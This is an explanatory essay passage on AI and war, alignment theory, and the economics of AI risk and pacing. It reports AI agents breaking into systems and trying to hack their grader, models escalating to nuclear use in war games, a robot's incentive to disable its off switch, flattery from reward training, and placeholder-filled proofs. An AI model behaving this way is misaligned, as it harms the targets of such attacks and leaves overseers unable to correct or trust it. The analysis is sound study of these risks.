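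Some leaders also want things that no bargain can provide, such as the destruction of another people. Hitler knew a good deal about the people he set out to murder, and better information would have made him more dangerous. In such cases the leader's aim causes the war, and a more intelligent machine would only help him pursue it.

### AI as a mediator

The most encouraging experiments concern ordinary political disagreements. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the "Habermas Machine", after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people can reach agreement through fair discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each person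 would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes to pick a winner. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people produced similar results. However, the human mediators were other participants, and the system couldn't check facts. The participants also had no army and no reason to bluff, and they didn't have to carry out what they agreed.

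Andrew Konya and colleagues tried a related method with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Between April and July 2024, more than 138 of them answered questions online. Language models helped turn their answers into joint statements, and the researchers looked for those that both sides supported. At least 84 percent of each side agreed with every statement in the final set, which included demands to world leaders. That much agreement is impressive so soon after the attacks of 7 October 2023, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the governments and armed groups that would have had to make concessions didn't take part.

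### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight invented nations in a game. Most of the models escalated conflicts, often suddenly. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. These models are now several generations old.

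Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). They played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

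At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's move with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, mostly because it held back. It won 75 percent of the games with a deadline because it escalated sharply when time was about to run out, which a safety test without deadlines would not have shown.

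The game's rules encouraged some of this aggression. The side that escalated further on a turn generally took territory from the other, and territory decided the winner. In Fearon's account, countries have a reason to compromise because war leaves both worse off. Fighting did weaken both sides' forces in Payne's game, but no compromise could make both sides winners, so the models' refusal to concede is not very surprising. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure most of the differences between models reliably.

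Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint when they asked eight models what a country should do in 151 written scenarios. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

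Part of the gap between the two studies is arithmetic. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

The remaining gap probably reflects the scoring, the opponents and the different models.

The models' inconsistency may matter more to a government that wants an AI adviser. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That difference could be a sensible response to the countries' different military doctrines. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions,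 so we don't know whether people would have been more consistent.

The two studies show that a model can reason fluently about deterrence without being cautious. They don't show what a government would do with an AI adviser, since real leaders can question the advice, consult others and delay. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

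### How AI could make war more likely

AI could lead to a preventive war. If a country expected a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI, it might attack while it still could. Fearon points out that a declining country may attack even if it does not fear invasion, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, and an AI system that improved its own successors could cause a very rapid shift.

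In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres. They hoped the threat would discourage anyone from trying. Israel made a similar attack in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and Iraq then continued its weapons programme in secret. But a country has much less reason to attack if it expects to catch up within months, as companies have often done with one another's models.

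AI could also reduce the losses of whoever starts a war. If robots replaced soldiers and each side's losses from fighting fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of splits that both sides preferred to war would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62. A small disagreement about the odds of winning would then be enough to rule out a deal.

Faster decisions are another danger. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. If each side's computers respond within seconds, nobody has time to make such a judgement. But the warning system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, and a better machine might not have raised the alarm.

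### Amodei's plan for a democratic lead

Amodei is less optimistic about peace than about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he says he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition and gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to become militarily superior, and would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hopes more and more countries would accept, until even the coalition's opponents were better off joining than competing.

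He also hopes AI could improve governments by helping judges apply the law more impartially, helping citizens claim services they are entitled to, and finding where voters agree. This might reduce war indirectly, since established democracies have very rarely fought one another.

Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* calls the plan badly underspecified. It asks how China would respond to an open American attempt to secure lasting supremacy, and whether Americans are confident enough in the plan to risk starting a war. Fearon's argument makes that worry more precise. China would have to believe that the coalition would still share the benefits once nobody could force it to, and countries can't enforce that kind of promise. The coalition could make its offer more believable by sharing chips and models now, but would give up some of its lead.

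Amodei could reply that an authoritarian government with a decisive lead would be worse, because it might not offer to share anything. That is a serious reason not to fall behind, but a weaker reason to seek military superiority, since a rough balance would also prevent such a government from dominating.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss some of these dangers. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each country would be able to warn the other promptly of serious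 incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi planned to develop the idea at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published shortly beforehand, reports doubts about what counts as an incident and who would answer on each side. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

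A hotline could still be useful, because AI agents have already broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. If American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington could explain at once instead of leaving Beijing to guess. But a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. To convince Beijing, Washington would probably have to hand over evidence, such as the agents' logs, that it would normally keep secret.

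## Whose objectives it would serve, and whether the upside is worth the risk

Better decisions are only better for achieving some objective. A brilliant adviser to a leader who wants war will help him fight it, and a capable machine would do the same. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be "quite sure" the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. He had recently watched a program learn to play checkers better than the man who wrote it.

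Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, a request that left out almost everything he cared about. He got exactly what he asked for, so his food and his relatives turned to gold too, and he starved.

### When a stronger machine does worse

Suppose a farmer asks a machine to choose how much fertiliser to spread. With x tonnes, the harvest is worth 20x − x² thousand dollars. Some of the fertiliser runs into a lake where her family swims and fishes, and the damage is as bad for them as losing x² thousand dollars. She cares about the lake but forgot to mention it.

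| Fertiliser | Harvest | Damage to the lake | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | $36,000 | $4,000 | $32,000 |
| 5 tonnes | $75,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 tonnes | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A crude machine that can compare only amounts up to 5 tonnes will choose 5, which happens to be the best amount for her. A better machine that compares every amount will choose 10, and she gains nothing. An even more capable one might find that draining the lake would make room for more crops.

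The farmer can add the lake to the objective next year only if the machine doesn't prevent the change, and Russell argues that a fixed objective gives it a reason to do so. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so disabling its off switch makes success more likely. The robot doesn't need to be conscious or afraid of death to disable the switch.

### Would a more intelligent machine have better goals?

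A machine clever enough to drain the lake could probably also predict that the farmer would be horrified, but that prediction wouldn't make it do what she wants. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will search just as deeply for ways to lose.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, reply that a fully rational being would recognise moral reasons and act on them. Even if they are right, engineers could build a machine that is excellent at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

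The thesis concerns what is possible, so we can't infer from it which goals training is likely to produce. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticised what he called a hidden assumption that AI would pursue one narrow goal with total consistency, and argued that language models are psychologically more complicated. In a LessWrong discussion, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter replied that pessimists had carefully argued for this conclusion rather than assuming it. Mixed motives may well be safer than a single obsession, but people have mixed motives and still do terrible things.

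### Russell's remedy

Russell thinks AI researchers made a mistake when they defined intelligence as success in pursuing a given objective. Under the three principles he proposes instead, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it doesn't know at first what those preferences are, and it learns about them mainly from what people choose to do.

A small calculation shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot is thinking of booking its owner a holiday. It believes there is a 60 percent chance that she would love the trip, worth 10 to her, and a 40 percent chance that she would hate it, worth −10. Booking at once has an expected value of

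0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot lets her stop the booking, and she knows her own mind, the trip goes ahead only when she would love it:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by a person's standards if she can stop it. It therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, since she will presumably use the switch only when the robot is doing something wrong.

But people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than booking at once if she is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. If the robot is 99 percent sure that she would love the trip, letting her decide is better only if she is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The robot therefore becomes less likely to accept correction as it becomes more confident.

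Russell doesn't want machines to obey unconditionally. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a five-year-old passenger switch it off on a busy road. He expects a machine to become more certain about what people want only as it becomes more correct. But Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2017 that if programmers make a mistake in the machine's model of what people might want, it can be confident but wrong, and keep going when told to stop.

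Russell and his colleagues have proved that, under certain assumptions, people are never worse off on average for having a machine of this kind. Companies mostly use a simpler method to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from their choices to score answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score highly. During that training the score is a fixed objective, so the King Midas problem can return. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

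### Learning values from text

Russell was right that machines could learn a lot about people's values from reading. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 situations, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

Working out what people want from what they do is hard. Lee Sedol made a move that lost a game of Go, but he didn't want to lose. From his moves alone, a machine could infer either that he wanted to win and made a mistake, or that he wanted to lose and played well. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and errors, and that even choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably find the right one. Text helps because players write about wanting to win, but the machine then has to assume that they mean what they write.

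Even a perfect record of what people want wouldn't show what they ought to want. For most of recorded history, most writers accepted slavery. A machine that had read everything up to 1700 and adopted the average view would have accepted it too. It could have found a few writers who condemned slavery, but counting texts would have given it no reason to side with them.

People also disagree with one another. Russell imagines a digital assistant that ignores everyone except the family it works for, and delays the United Nations secretary-general's plane so that its owner can get to his anniversary dinner. He also imagines one that refuses to cook for its hungry owner because people in South Sudan need help more urgently. Its impartiality is admirable, but few people would buy it.

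Adding up people's utilities doesn't settle such conflicts, because nobody knows how to compare one person's scale with another's. Suppose a town can use a piece of land as a park, which Ann prefers, or a car park, which Ben prefers. If the machine gives each person's favourite a utility of 1 and the alternative 0, the result is a tie. If it doubles all of Ben's utilities, the car park wins. But Ben's own choices would be the same on either scale, so the machine can't learn from them which scale is right.

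Preferences also change over time. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has now or those they will have in 13 years, and he worries that it might gradually influence people to want whatever is easiest to provide. Philosophers have argued about most of these questions for centuries, but in practice the companies that build AI systems and the governments that regulate them will have to choose answers. A machine that does what its owner wants may still harm everyone else.

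### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

Machines pursuing the wrong objective became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents from more than one company broke into computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the most serious case, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents cooperated closely and also tried to hack the program that graded their work.

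This looks a lot like the King Midas problem. The developers wanted to measure how well the agents could do a task, but the agents targeted the grader. The agents had almost certainly read during training that breaking into other people's computers is wrong, so more reading would probably not have prevented this behavior.

The incident caused very little economic damage, and nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that an equally badly behaved group with greater abilities could take over much of the internet, perhaps within six to 12 months, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast depends on how quickly companies improve their defences. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* leaves open whether these attacks show that the technology is uncontrollable or that companies have been negligent. Either explanation is a reason for caution, because careless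 companies would also be running the more powerful systems.

### If machines decide well but people lose their place

People might lose something important even if machines always pursued the right objectives. Russell mentions E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a vast machine for everything until it breaks down. A well-designed machine might predict this dependence and require people to do some things for themselves. But Russell writes that effort is tiring, and people may choose machines that help a little more than is good for them.

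Some evidence suggests that people lose skills this way. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before they had the AI, but in only 22 percent when they later worked without it. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

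The mathematician Jun-Yong Park (2026) worries in *Automation Without Understanding* about losing the people who can check what machines produce. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and simplified it so that others could build on it. Another team asked an automated system to translate the proof into the proof-checking language Lean, but it filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted even though they proved nothing.

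Park wants governments to fund mathematical training and require AI systems to present the claims behind important decisions in a form that other people and programs can check. He concedes that even a valid proof can start from a false premise or serve the wrong objective. As a mathematician, he has an interest in more funding for mathematics, but his point applies equally to doctors and engineers who have to notice when a machine is wrong.

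Losing a skill isn't always serious, however. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. Machines can also improve people's skills. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players' moves had improved since AlphaGo, partly because the players tried more new ideas. The players still had to choose every move themselves in matches, whereas a doctor can let an AI assistant do the looking.

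A related worry is that people could lose power little by little, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in 2025. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If machines do most of the work, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, as already happens in some countries where rulers get their income from minerals. This could happen without any machine rebelling. A company that lets AI make its decisions overtakes one that waits for human approval, other companies copy it, and each step seems sensible at the time.

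There are good reasons to think the decline isn't inevitable. Pensioners mostly don't work, but they are politically powerful in many democracies because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic. People could also own shares in the machines, or have their own AI systems to argue for them. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and pensioners depend on younger people who expect to grow old themselves. Citizens would need to secure similar protection while governments still needed their work.

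### How much risk is the upside worth?

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He says that he made up the risk to illustrate the argument. Society should keep using the AI as long as

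yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. Using the AI for the first year loses 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and gains 0.10, so it is worth doing.

As people get richer, another dollar adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly this happens depends on their utility function. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life is then

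6 + ln c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The cost catches up with the gain when this reaches 10, so ln c = 4 and people are about 55 times as rich as today. Getting there takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of extinction along the way is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33 percent

This result is sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, which is more than the gain, so people should stop immediately.

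Most economists assume that people are more cautious than log utility implies. They measure this caution as risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If risk aversion is 2, Jones's utility function becomes 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with unlimited wealth. People would then use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a total risk of about 4 percent. If risk aversion is 3, they would stop after 2.4 years and accept about 2 percent. Jones (2025) summarised these findings in a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and gave the acceptable risk for cautious people as 2 percent or less.

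The answer changes again if AI also helps people live longer. Jones considers a single risk of extinction when people first switch on the AI, and asks how high it could be before they should refuse:

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent |
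| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent |

For cautious people, halving the death rate is worth far more than unlimited wealth, because a fourth television adds far less to a comfortable life than another hundred years would. Someone who might die of cancer anyway may also accept some risk of dying from AI if AI lowers their overall risk of death.

Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people feel these are very different, since humanity could recover from losing 10 percent of its population. People would also differ in how much risk they would accept. The poor have more to gain from growth, and Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may be less cautious than most people. If so, the people building AI may accept risks that most of those affected would refuse.

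In the May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) added that the benefits will probably arrive slowly because of bottlenecks, while the harms could come quickly. The table therefore makes AI look better than it should, because its figures are based on the growth and longer lives beginning at once.

Jones also argued for spending much more on safety. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over 20 years, that is around 5 percent of national income a year. The calculation ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk, but Jones thinks it easily justifies spending $100 billion a year in the United States. Companies have too little reason to spend this much, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

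### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom is more willing than Jones's cautious people to accept risk, mainly because he expects much longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age about 0.07 percent of people die each year, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years of life. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

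(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends on medicine defeating ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure also rests on the assumption that a person should value the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, and his later calculations allow for this.

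He then asks how long people should wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In a simplified version of his model, each year of waiting kills 1 in 40 people and reduces the risk of catastrophe, P, by a fraction r. Waiting another year is worthwhile if

0.975 × [1 − P × (1 − r)] > 1 − P

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research halves it every year, people should wait four years before launching. If research cuts it by a tenth every year, they should wait nine. If research cuts it by only a hundredth every year, they should launch immediately, because too many people would die during a wait that barely reduced the risk.

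The calculation's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for the near future. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the nine-year wait becomes 19 years. The true answer is somewhere in between, because death rates will rise as the world's population ages.

In many cases, Bostrom favors developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. Researchers would learn most once they could study the actual system. The strategy assumes that developers would control the finished system well enough to study it, and that competitors would let them wait.

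The calculation also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent every future life, while a delay would only postpone the benefits, so giving weight to future generations usually favours waiting longer. Bostrom said in a LessWrong discussion of his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he wouldn't endorse its perspective all things considered, but thought it was one part of a reasonable view. A critic there expected people to quote the paper in favour of going faster anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as arguing for going faster and called that position abhorrent.

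### Stopping or slowing down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers don't choose an AI's goals directly. Training rewards behaviour, and the goals that develop may only resemble what the developers intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to diverge from ours in the same way, and think people would get no second attempt if it then took control.

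Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain because experience with weaker systems may not apply to one that can outwit its makers. They therefore want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing facilities needed to build it and on research into better AI methods. Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In his own model, the best choice is never to launch if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, so much of the disagreement is about how high the risk is and how much research can reduce it. Nobody can measure the risk directly, and the 2026 incidents are much stronger evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour than that everyone will die.

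Amodei takes a position between these two. In January 2026 he was urging democracies to move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September he had concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do together.

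He wants outside inspectors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and speed limits, and governments to seek a worldwide agreement. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the simpler models of the time. He argues that even "an extra year or two" of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

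In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that developers and governments can change the chance of an AI disaster, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that starts with a single number for the risk, although Bostrom's model does let the risk fall as research advances.

Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help improve later ones. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), which adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers six more generations of models, over which the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.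 The longer legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, much closer to the year or two that Amodei wants.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, thinks even that is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he wants it to pause AI research now and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

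The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, Alberto reports, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Rivalry between states is therefore a serious obstacle to even a modest delay.

### Getting the benefits from narrower systems

There may be a middle course between building a general-purpose AI and building none at all. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and the Swedish mammogram program finds cancers, but neither can run a company or attack a computer network. Developers could build more systems like these and postpone the ones that pursue goals in the wider world.

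Some researchers want to separate knowledge from action even in very capable systems. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. It would generate possible explanations for the available data and use all of them to answer questions with probabilities. It could also estimate the chance that another AI agent's next action would cause serious harm, so that software could block the action if the chance was too high.

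Companies have strong reasons to build agents anyway, because customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that only gives advice. Turning a system that answers questions into one that acts on its answers also takes little extra software. Even a system that never acts can help a person design a weapon. Narrower systems also would not deliver everything the optimists want. Russell thinks a general-purpose AI would bring far greater benefits than a collection of specialised ones, and his plan for ending poverty depends on machines that can do any job.

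The case for narrower systems is strongest in medicine. Trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug, and a general-purpose AI would have to run them too. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would justify waiting much longer for superintelligence. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, he writes, a 50-year delay might cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would today.

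In Jones's model, people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a 29 percent chance of extinction for an AI that brings rapid growth and halves the death rate. If specialised systems had already halved the death rate, the general-purpose AI would add only the growth, and the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 4 percent.
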